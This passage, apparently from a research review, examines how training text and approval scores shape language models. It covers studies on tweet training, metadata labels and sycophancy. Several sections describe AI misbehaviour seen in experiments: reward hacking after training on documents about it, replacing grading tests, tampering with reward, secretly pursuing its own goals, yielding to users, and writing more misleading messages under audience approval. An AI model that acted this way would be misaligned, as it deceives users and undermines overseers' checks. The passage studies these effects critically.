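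Web addresses are easier to obtain as labels, because crawls already include them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks. A model trained on the same data without domain names averaged 55.7 percent, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The researchers trained each model only once, though they expected little variation between runs.

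The labels also gave users some control. On a test of everyday knowledge, the labelled model scored 60.9 percent when its prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output much rarer.

Replacing the addresses with random codes worked just as well on the benchmarks, as long as pages from the same site shared a code. The model seems to benefit from being shown which pages belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may learn to concentrate on useful sites, or may only organise the text better without learning to tell good text from bad. Sorting by site would also do little to separate careful reporting from thin product lists when a magazine publishes both under one domain name.

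Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labeling useful text can help a model learn from it when much of the training data is junk. They mixed useful facts with junk that made up seven-eighths of the training data. When the junk resembled random facts, the model stored far less useful knowledge unless training went on much longer. Adding a special token to the useful text reduced this loss. With the token, a model that saw each useful fact 300 times stored about as much as one that saw it 100 times without any junk. But the junk in these experiments was random, whereas affiliate pages share a bias, and a model can learn a repeated claim more easily than noise.

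Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial text that the researchers generated from formal grammars, which let them control what the labels revealed. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden source of a text from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. If the same happens with web text, a model that has relied on labels may be less able to tell from a short question like "Which blender should I buy?" what kind of answer the customer wants.

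### What post-training changes

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether later training can undo what a model has learned. They took ordinary models that were 50 or 90 percent through training and used the labels for the rest. On the task of not revealing personal information, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. The one that switched halfway scored 0.0018, and switching later gave worse results. Switching late also made models easier to attack. One round of searching for bad prompts did as much damage to a model that switched late as ten rounds did to the model trained with labels throughout.

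In a post about their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers propose the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for it. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the later training didn't use reinforcement learning, which they had tried without getting competitive results. The experiment supports the premise that some of what a model learns in pretraining remains after post-training, but only for features of text that a program can detect.

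The kind of post-training may affect a model's aims more than the amount does. Douglas and colleagues prove that a model becomes a better player if developers repeatedly retrain it on its own games and have it complete winning ones. In the card game, the model initially starts with a diamond in a third of its games, then in half, two-thirds and four-fifths after successive rounds of retraining. Its win rate rises from 67 to 90 percent over these rounds and approaches 100 with further rounds. The model had already seen the winning moves in pretraining, and retraining on results made it use them more consistently.

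Whether this helps or harms users depends on what developers reward. If they reward accurate advice about blenders, the same process should make affiliate habits less common. If they reward answers that users rate highly, some of the techniques that affiliate pages use to earn commissions may also raise ratings, such as claiming to have tested a product and then giving a confident verdict. Training would then reinforce those techniques in the model.

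## An experiment that trained models on popular posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how popular text affects a language model by training one copy on popular tweets and another on unpopular ones. They reported that training on short, popular tweets made models worse at reasoning and at handling long texts, and more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also reported higher scores for psychopathy and narcissism on a personality questionnaire. The evidence is fairly good for the loss of reasoning but weak for the changes in personality.

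### Four assistants and 1.22 million tokens

The researchers used continual pretraining, which means resuming the same next-token prediction used in ordinary pretraining, but on new text, after a model's main training has ended. Developers do this to update a model or prepare it for a particular field. The new text is usually much smaller in volume and narrower in scope than the original, so the model can lose skills that aren't needed to predict it. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

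Xing and colleagues started with four small models that had already been trained as assistants. One was Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the others were Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion. They sorted tweets into "junk" and control sets in two ways, the first of which used engagement. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, based on reactions such as likes and reposts. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of zero. This definition ignores what a tweet says, so the junk set could include a widely shared one-line flood warning, and a long conspiracy theory that nobody liked could be in the control set.

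For the second definition, a GPT model classified each tweet by its content. Conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about an ideal life counted as junk, and accurate and thoughtful tweets went into the control set.

Each training set had 1.22 million tokens, about one five-millionth of Olmo 3's training mix, and the models trained on it three times. Training on raw tweets also makes an assistant worse at following instructions, so the researchers then trained every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. They gave the original models the same tuning to make the comparison fair.

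### Science questions and long texts

The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. When the researchers asked Llama to think step by step, it answered 72.1 percent correctly after training on the control tweets and 57.2 percent after training on short, popular ones. Mixtures scored in between, with 71.2 percent at one-fifth junk, 69.3 at half and 64.1 at four-fifths. Most of the loss came when junk made up more than half of the training text.

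The researchers tested how well the models handled long texts with RULER, a set of artificial tasks in which a model must find or combine information, here in texts of about 4,000 tokens. In one task, the model has to pick out the most common words in a long list. Llama's score on this task fell from 83.7 after training on control tweets to 52.3 after training on junk. The researchers tested safety with AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how dangerous each response was, and the researchers rescaled its ratings so that 100 was the most dangerous.

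The table gives each model's score after the control tweets, followed by its score after the short, popular ones.

| Model | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER overall | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 |

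Every change was for the worse, but the headline figures come from Llama, the most sensitive of the four models. Qwen3 4B lost 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge and less than one on RULER. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a different sample of questions would typically change the difference between two models by one or two points. Even the smaller losses in the reasoning column are probably too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. However, the tables give only one figure for each model and training set, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

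Tweets that the GPT model judged to be junk did less damage. Llama scored 67.7 percent on ARC-Challenge with reasoning after training on them, and 76.6 percent after training on the accurate and thoughtful ones. The loss disappeared when the better tweets made up a fifth of the mixture. Xing and colleagues conclude that engagement measures something that a judgement of quality does not.

### The damage from ordinary text

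Some of Llama's decline in performance came from continual pretraining itself. Xing and colleagues measured this by training Llama on two other collections of the same size. One came from C4, the filtered web crawl that Dodge and colleagues examined, and the other was a random sample of tweets.

| Training text for Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER overall | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
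| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Ordinary web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, about half as much as the junk did. Long, unpopular tweets lowered it only half as much as the web pages, so comparing the junk with them makes it look unusually harmful. Llama scored 14.9 points lower after training on junk than after training on those tweets, but 9.4 points lower than after training on web pages and 9.6 lower than after training on random tweets. The last two figures are better estimates of the harm from choosing short, popular posts over ordinary text.

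On the other two tests, the random tweets caused about three-quarters as much damage as the junk set on RULER and nearly four-fifths as much on AdvBench. Only about 3 percent of the tweets in the whole collection had a popularity above 500, so popularity can't be the main reason for those losses. A more likely reason is that half of all the tweets had no more than 30 tokens, which gives a model no practice at using long texts.

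The rise in AdvBench risk is also less surprising given earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which Xing and colleagues cite. It found that further training can weaken an assistant's refusals even when the new text is harmless. Training on C4 pages, which were not chosen for their likes, raised the risk from 61.4 to 75.2.

### Popularity and length apart

The junk tweets differed from the control tweets in both popularity and length, so the researchers also tested each difference alone. To test length, they trained one Llama model on tweets with fewer than 30 tokens and another on tweets with more than 100, regardless of popularity. To test popularity, they trained one model on tweets with a popularity above 500 and another on tweets with a popularity of zero, regardless of length.

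| How the two training sets differed | Fall in ARC-Challenge with reasoning | Fall in RULER | Rise in AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Popularity only | 16.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| Both | 17.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 |

The abstract describes popularity as a better indicator of the harm than length. This is true of reasoning, but length had a larger effect on the other two scores, more than four times as large on AdvBench. The last row also uses control model scores that differ from those given earlier, including 74.9 percent instead of 72.1 on ARC-Challenge. With the earlier scores, the rise in risk would be 20.8 points instead of 11.2.

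The reasoning result is still the study's best evidence that selecting text by engagement matters. A model trained on popular tweets of any length scored 54.1 percent, while one trained on short tweets of any popularity scored 65.2 percent. Something about popular tweets other than their length must have hurt the first model's reasoning on this test.

It is unclear what that was, because a tweet can be popular for many reasons. Xing and colleagues point out that a badly written post may do well because its author is famous. The two sets may also cover different subjects, and the researchers didn't match them by subject or author. They did rule out two simple explanations. The junk set's vocabulary was about as varied as the control set's, and exact copies made up only 5.1 percent of the junk tweets, compared with 14.1 percent of the control tweets.

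Xing and colleagues also compared the tone of the two sets. The short, popular tweets scored higher on automated measures of anger, insults and toxicity, and about three times as high for negative sentiment. This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets. The popular tweets also used words such as "I" and "my" about four times as often. Xing and colleagues treat these differences as possible explanations for the models' behaviour. Testing them would require training sets that differ in only one of these ways, such as popular tweets with and without anger.

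### Answers without reasoning

The researchers had GPT-4o mini sort the models' wrong answers on ARC-Challenge by type of error. The most common error among models trained on junk was to answer without any reasoning, even though the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

| | Trained on short tweets | Trained on short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,172 | 402 | 501 |
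| Share with no reasoning | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| Share with reasoning but no plan | 35.9% | 10.6% |
| Share with a factual error | 33.3% | 11.8% |

By these figures, about 120 wrong answers from the first model had no reasoning, compared with about 375 from the second. Wrong answers with factual errors fell from about 134 to 59, perhaps because a model that writes only a letter has fewer chances to state a false fact.

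The length of the training texts can explain most of this result. A model that has just been trained on very short texts gives a higher probability to short answers, and an assistant that writes down no intermediate steps does worse on questions that need them. Much of what the model learned may therefore be wording, in the sense used in the previous section. Xing and colleagues call the skipped reasoning the main "lesion", and Fortune (2025) introduced the study alongside research linking viral videos to shorter attention spans in young people, but most of the result can be explained without the medical comparison.

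But skipped steps can't explain all of the damage. When the researchers tested Llama without asking for any reasoning, it still scored 41.6 percent after training on junk, compared with 46.2 percent after training on the control tweets. That loss of 4.6 points is much smaller than the loss of 14.9 points.

The researchers also tried to repair the reasoning without more training. They showed the junk-trained model a criticism of each answer and asked it to revise. When the model wrote the criticism itself, it made more errors than before. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o mini, it skipped reasoning about as often as it originally had, and many answers improved. But GPT-4o mini could also point out mistakes of fact and logic, so some of the improvement probably came from GPT-4o mini's knowledge rather than abilities that Llama had kept.

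### Incomplete recovery

More training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the Alpaca instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which came to 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Their best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with reasoning and 9 points below it on RULER, and their AdvBench risk was 17.4 points higher. Further pretraining on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets, followed by instruction tuning, helped less.

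The paper concludes that the damage is deeply internalised, but it measures the remaining gap against the original model, which was never trained on tweets. Llama also lost 5.1 points on ARC-Challenge after training on the control tweets, so some of the 17.3-point gap probably wasn't caused by the junk tweets. A fairer comparison would train the control model on the same 50,000 examples and then measure the gap between it and the junk-trained model.

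The repair was also modest compared with the post-training that developers use today. Reinforcement learning like Olmo 3's, for example, rewards correct answers, so it could bring back the reasoning steps that lead to them. Xing and colleagues didn't try this. Their result shows that ordinary instruction tuning is not enough to repair the damage, but not how hard the repair would be with stronger methods.

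### The personality scores

The questionnaire, TRAIT, consists of multiple-choice questions based on personality tests for people. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) explains that a model's score for a trait is the share of its properly formatted answers that choose the high-trait option. Llama's psychopathy score of 75.7 percent after training on junk is the study's most alarming number, but training on the control tweets also raised the score substantially.

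| Model | Psychopathy, original | After control tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

About half of the increase in Llama's psychopathy score came from long tweets that nobody had liked, so that half can't be an effect of popularity. The larger Qwen2.5 model's score barely changed. Qwen3 4B scored much lower after training on junk than it had originally, and someone who looked only at that model might conclude that popular tweets reduce psychopathy.

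The scores for mixtures of junk and control tweets are also erratic. The paper's two tables of results for Llama, one in the main text and one in the appendix, give the same scores for the model trained only on junk but different scores for the others.

| Share of junk | Psychopathy, appendix | Psychopathy, main text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| 20% | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 29.4 | 57.2 |
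| 80% | 74.1 | 55.8 |
| 100% | 75.7 | 75.7 |

At 50 percent junk, the psychopathy score is below the control level in one table and well above it in the other. If the tables come from separate training runs, they suggest a score can change by more than 25 points from one run to the next. Under the second definition of junk, Llama scored 25.8 after training only on good tweets, 9.3 when 80 percent of the tweets were judged to be junk, and 46.1 when all of them were. Only the increase between 80 and 100 percent junk looks like an effect of bad text.

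The results for other traits were also mixed. Llama scored higher on narcissism and lower on agreeableness when trained on short, popular tweets than when trained on the control tweets, but it also scored higher on extraversion. Its openness score rose from 52.5 to about 70 after training on either kind of tweet.

Even a stable score would be limited evidence of a lasting trait. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a model that normally scored low on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Its scores rose to near the top of the scale when one specially learned word was included in its system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models trained on it, found that post-training removed most of the effect on the same three traits. A system prompt that described the model as helpful,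 honest and harmless lowered all three scores.

The model may therefore choose a callous answer only because it has learned to predict callous text. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the junk-trained Llama's score, since it had just been trained on tweets that were angrier and more self-centred than the control tweets. To show that the model itself had become more callous, researchers would need to test its behaviour on ordinary tasks, such as whether its advice to a customer favours the seller at her expense.

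### From small updates to full pretraining

Xing and colleagues designed the experiment to find out what happens when someone updates a finished model with a narrow stream of posts, and they don't claim that their training sets resemble the web. They argue that the broad mix of text in ordinary pretraining offers less protection in that case. Their results with mixed training sets suggest that including other text can prevent much of the harm to reasoning. When a fifth of the tokens were junk, Llama's score on ARC-Challenge was only 0.9 points lower than with no junk.

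The comparison was also between two extremes. Short tweets made up 51 percent of the collection and popular ones 2.84 percent. If length and popularity are unrelated, which is roughly what the researchers found, only about 1.5 percent of tweets were both short and popular, and about 0.6 percent were both long and unpopular. Most tweets a crawler would collect belong to neither set.

The size of the damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the model. The RULER scores after junk and control tweets differed by 18.7 points in the main experiment, but by only 4.3 points at a tenth of that learning rate. At ten times the main experiment's rate, even the model trained on control tweets scored only 40.3. A developer who trained a model at the lower rate would see much less harm from the same tweets, although the model would also learn less from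 them.

There is little evidence on whether larger models are more robust. The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B on the short, popular tweets, and its ARC-Challenge score without reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7, a drop similar to the 8B model's 5.9-point loss. They didn't train the 70B model on control tweets, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the tweets being short and popular.

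*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, as submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, described its aim as "to causally isolate data quality". The latest version omits this phrase from its abstract and has the new subtitle "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X". Xing and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other platforms. On Reddit, for example, people often write longer arguments and explanations, so popular posts there might harm reasoning less, or not at all. The most useful replication would repeat each training run several times, because the two tables for Llama suggest that some of the differences may be smaller than the variation between runs.

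### Popular text and the wish to be popular

The study measured the models' abilities, safety and questionnaire answers, but no test gave a model a chance to seek engagement. The study used like counts only to sort the tweets into sets, so a model trained on the popular set could learn how such tweets read without learning that people had liked them.

The two sets also don't separate writers who wanted likes from writers who didn't, because a long tweet written for attention can get no likes, while a short flood warning meant for neighbours can spread widely. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of selection and gives little evidence about adaptation.

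Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by training one copy of a model on the winning headlines from the tests in the Upworthy archive and another on the losing ones. This would hold the subject and the publisher constant. The winners would total roughly half a million words, a little over half the size of the sets that Xing and colleagues used.

If the model trained on winners wrote more tempting headlines, the researchers could test whether it had an aim by changing the reward, as in the blender example. They could ask both models for an accurate headline and mention that the site now promotes headlines with few clicks. A model whose aim was to get its headlines promoted would then write duller ones.

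## Experiments on whether the pursuit of a score passes from text to model

A model could come to pursue a score in two ways. It might learn to do so from its training text, by predicting people who chased the score or documents that describe such behaviour. Or developers might score the model's own output and train it on whatever does well. Either could lead to the same misleading blender review. But pursuit learned from text should appear before anyone has scored the model's output, while pursuit learned from scoring should appear only afterwards and should change when the score does.

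The closest experiments on inherited pursuit use documents about AI systems, not product reviews or popular posts.

### Documents that describe reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model can learn to reward hack from text that only describes it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of fictional documents, one about a Claude that always reward hacks when it can and the other about a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour, and both used reward hacking terms about equally often, so any difference between models trained on the two sets should come mainly from what the documents claimed.

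They continued training several base models on either the pro-hacking set (149.9 million tokens) or the anti-hacking set (92.3 million tokens), going through it three times. Most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens, which suggests that the difference in size mattered little.

The test tasks gave the models a reason to cheat. One asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a response counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. Another asked for a social media strategy that would maximise predicted engagement. The models could first write notes in a scratchpad that the researchers told them was hidden from oversight. Another model then judged the responses and searched the notes for reasoning about how to maximise reward.

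| Model and measure | Before | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

XL was the largest in a series of internal models, and Haiku was a separate base model. The results for reward hacking were less consistent in the rest of the series. A model labelled L did not hack more after training on the pro-hacking documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Reward-seeking reasoning rose in every model, with larger increases in the larger ones.

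The rise in reasoning is better evidence than anything in the tweet experiment that a model can pick up an aim from text. In one response that the researchers picked as an illustration, the model wrote in its notes that its goal was to maximise likes, shares and comments "by any means necessary", then recommended clickbait titles.

However, the documents were about Claude, and the tests asked the model to respond as an assistant. A model that had only learned a fact about a character named Claude could write the same notes. With affiliate pages, an experimenter can check whether the model has adopted the writer's aim or only knows about it by asking the model to advise a customer. That test doesn't work when the writer in the documents is the assistant. Researchers could instead write documents about a rival company's assistant and check whether the model's behaviour as Claude also changed.

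The anti-hacking documents had the side effect of raising reward-seeking reasoning in XL from 0.5 to 2.2 percent, an increase that Hu and colleagues confirmed from the transcripts. Some of those documents argued that doing what the user intends is the best way to maximise reward, which discourages cheating but still presents reward as the goal. Advice to bloggers that honest writing ranks best in search results likewise still presents ranking as the goal.

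### What survived post-training

Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers. Afterwards, the model trained on pro-hacking documents was more deceptive and more inclined to match users' political views. In programming tasks where a flaw let the model replace the tests that graded it, it tried to replace them in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for the model trained on neither set of documents.

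More realistic post-training removed most of these effects. The researchers tried supervised training on conversations and, separately, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to replace the tests fell to zero or nearly zero, and the increase in deception disappeared with one small exception. Reward hacking remained slightly higher after every method, though some differences could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues expect that using both kinds of training in sequence, as developers do, would weaken the effects further.

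In another experiment, they took models that showed little reward-seeking reasoning after supervised training and trained them with a grader that accepted reward hacks as well as proper solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those that had earlier trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had affected how the models responded to a later reward, even though supervised training had almost hidden their influence.

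Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They used far more text about reward hacking than a model would normally encounter and put it all at the end of training. The extra training also made the models somewhat less capable.

### Gaming that spreads to other tasks

Other researchers have trained models to game a score and then tested whether they would do so in other settings. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in some environments also exploited flaws in unfamiliar ones. In another study, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly sophisticated opportunities to cheat, and some went on to tamper with their own reward. A model can therefore learn something more general than a single trick. Both studies trained models specifically to game a score, so neither shows that ordinary text would have the same effect.

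Pretraining text might still affect whether a model that learns to cheat from a reward also misbehaves beyond cheating. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes researchers whose models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. This wider misbehaviour decreased when the researchers added one line to the training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable. They hypothesise that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the added line broke the association.

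### Text about AI throughout pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a more realistic experiment than Hu and colleagues', because the researchers varied the text from the beginning of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages. One model got the ordinary data. For another, they removed most text about AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

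They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the system's own. The researchers had generated matching documents for 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
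|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The added bad behaviour made no difference on questions without matching documents, so there is little sign that it taught the model a general disposition. The added good behaviour did carry over to those questions. The second row is the most relevant to web text because it shows the effect of removing pages that people had posted for their own reasons. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, and a model that knows little about AI systems might choose differently because it doesn't recognise the situation.

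After identical post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action on 34 percent of the first group of questions, and the model trained on good behaviour did so on 9 percent. The model trained on added bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the documents late in training instead, some of the harm lasted. An early summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that further training on harmless material moved models part of the way back toward their behaviour before post-training.

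The researchers trained each model only once, and multiple-choice questions show what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, rather than what the model itself would do in a long task. Most of the bad actions involved power or deception, not scores.

An informal forum post connects this experiment to metrics. It argues that alarming claims about AI spread more widely online than reassuring ones, so a model trained on the web will predict worse behavior from AI systems than they actually show, and may then behave worse itself. The post gives no figures for the difference in spread, and the evidence from Upworthy is mixed, since negative words slightly raised clicks there but words associated with fear lowered them. If the argument is right, a metric could change a model's behavior by skewing which claims about AI it learns from, without passing on any writer's aim.

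### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks like the pursuit of approval, and it appears even in some models that nobody has trained for approval. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user who held some opinion, then asked the models about the same subject. Larger models agreed with the user much more often. The amount of reinforcement learning from human ratings made little difference, and even models with none showed the effect.

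Ethan Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to agree from online discussions between people with similar views. If so, a model would predict agreement because the next speaker in such a discussion usually agrees, and it would not need any wish to please.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and got a different result (*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, 2023). Two of the larger models, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user 53.7 and 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement did not increase with size, but some of OpenAI's instruction-trained models were clearly sycophantic. In the comments, Ethan Perez asked whether the difference came from averaging probabilities instead of counting how often the agreeable answer was the more likely one. Counting gave similar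 results, and so did a prompt closer to the original. Another commenter pointed out that people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others, so a base model's behaviour should depend on which kind the prompt resembles.

Later studies suggest that these disagreements arose partly because sycophancy includes more than one behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to finished assistants. They added a claim such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly without it. They measured the model's lead, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one, and then calculated

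push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 percent and B 10 percent, a lead of 2.08. With the claim, the probabilities become 50 and 40 percent and the lead falls to 0.22, a push of 1.86. If a model started at 98 and 1 percent, a lead of 4.58, the same push would leave its own answer about 15 times as likely as B. A researcher who counted only changed answers would rate the second model as less sycophantic, although the claim reduced both leads by the same amount.

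Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. But every base model already responded to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. A sentence that merely mentioned B as one of the options had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim, so much of the effect wasn't deference. One would also expect a model to give weight to experts if it had learned which claims tend to be right. However, the user's own insistence usually moved the models more than the professor's claim did, which is harder to explain as a response to evidence.

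The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. If the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they had low confidence in, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they were most confident in. In the Tülu-3 family, this tendency to give way was strongest after supervised training on examples, and training on preferences between responses then reduced it, so optimising for approval can't be the whole explanation there.

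*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that models yielded to users earlier in training, and in most model lineages this happened before post-training. The study tested 741 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from 30 lineages. Each test supplied a moral verdict as the assistant's first answer, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. Because the models had not written that answer themselves, they had less reason to keep it than the models in the study by Yao and colleagues had to keep theirs.

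The base model Olmo 3 7B probably learned much of its yielding from text written for assistants, not from ordinary web pages. An opposing opinion initially raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points compared with the neutral remark. The figure reached 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when Olmo's developers add instructions and responses to the training mix. In Apertus v1 8B, yielding stayed low until supervised training. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint.

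Post-training also changed the questions on which models gave in to pressure. After controlling for how models responded without pressure, base models' behaviour predicted at most 15 percent of the remaining variation between questions in six assistants that had had supervised and preference training. The checkpoint after preference training predicted 85 to 98 percent of that variation. A base model and the assistant made from it can therefore give in about equally often, but on different questions.

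Even a base model trained only on web pages might have learned its sycophancy from chatbots rather than people. Newer crawls can contain conversations with chatbots that developers had trained on users' ratings, so if one company's training rewarded sycophancy, another company's model could learn it from those pages.

### Retelling a story

People who retell stories keep some details more reliably than others. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes a typical experiment, in which 1,080 people passed on short stories in chains of three. One story, about a disease outbreak at a hospital, included a disgusting detail about the source of the infection in half of its chains and a neutral detail in the other half.

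Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT material from earlier studies of this kind. In five preregistered experiments, the model showed biases towards much the same content as people do, including negative, threatening and social information and details that fit gender stereotypes. They infer that such content is widespread in the training data and warn that models could magnify people's preference for it.

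Small preferences can add up over a chain of retellings. Suppose a threatening detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving each retelling and a neutral one 80 percent. Their chances of surviving three retellings are 73 and 51 percent. After ten, they are 35 and 11 percent, so the threatening detail is more than three times as likely to remain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass texts along longer chains and found that the texts drifted toward typical end states. They were drawn more strongly toward a typical level of toxicity than toward a typical length. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) found one difference between models and people. Retellings tended to get longer in a chain of 15 models, while people usually shorten them.

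The retelling experiments give no evidence that clicks cause a model's preference for threatening details, though a news site that selects headlines by clicks could strengthen it. Psychologists were studying how rumours change in retelling in the 1940s, long before websites counted likes. ChatGPT had also been through post-training, which could have changed what it leaves out of a summary. Still, its retellings suggest that a model can favour attention-catching content without aiming to catch attention. A researcher could test whether ChatGPT had that aim by telling it that the next reader wants only the dullest facts and seeing whether it adjusted.

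### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the score is explicit and applies to the model's own writing. Two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. The table shows results from a second method, in which they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

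| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

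The abstract reports a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase of about 3 percentage points. If each figure comes from one message for each of the 1,024 test items, that is a rise from about 17 messages to 49, which is too large to be due to chance. The evidence from sales is much weaker, since Llama's increase would be about three pitches. In the last row, approval rose while disinformation fell, so more approval doesn't always mean less accuracy. The gain in approval held up in the one case El and Zou checked with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

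The training itself uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. What makes the pursuit newly rewarded is that the texts come from the model, and that the audience has chosen between them. Suppose a model's drafts are misleading with probability s, and a misleading draft beats an honest one 60 percent of the time. If the model writes two drafts and learns to reproduce the winner, the share of misleading drafts becomes

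new share = s² + 2s(1 − s) × 0.6

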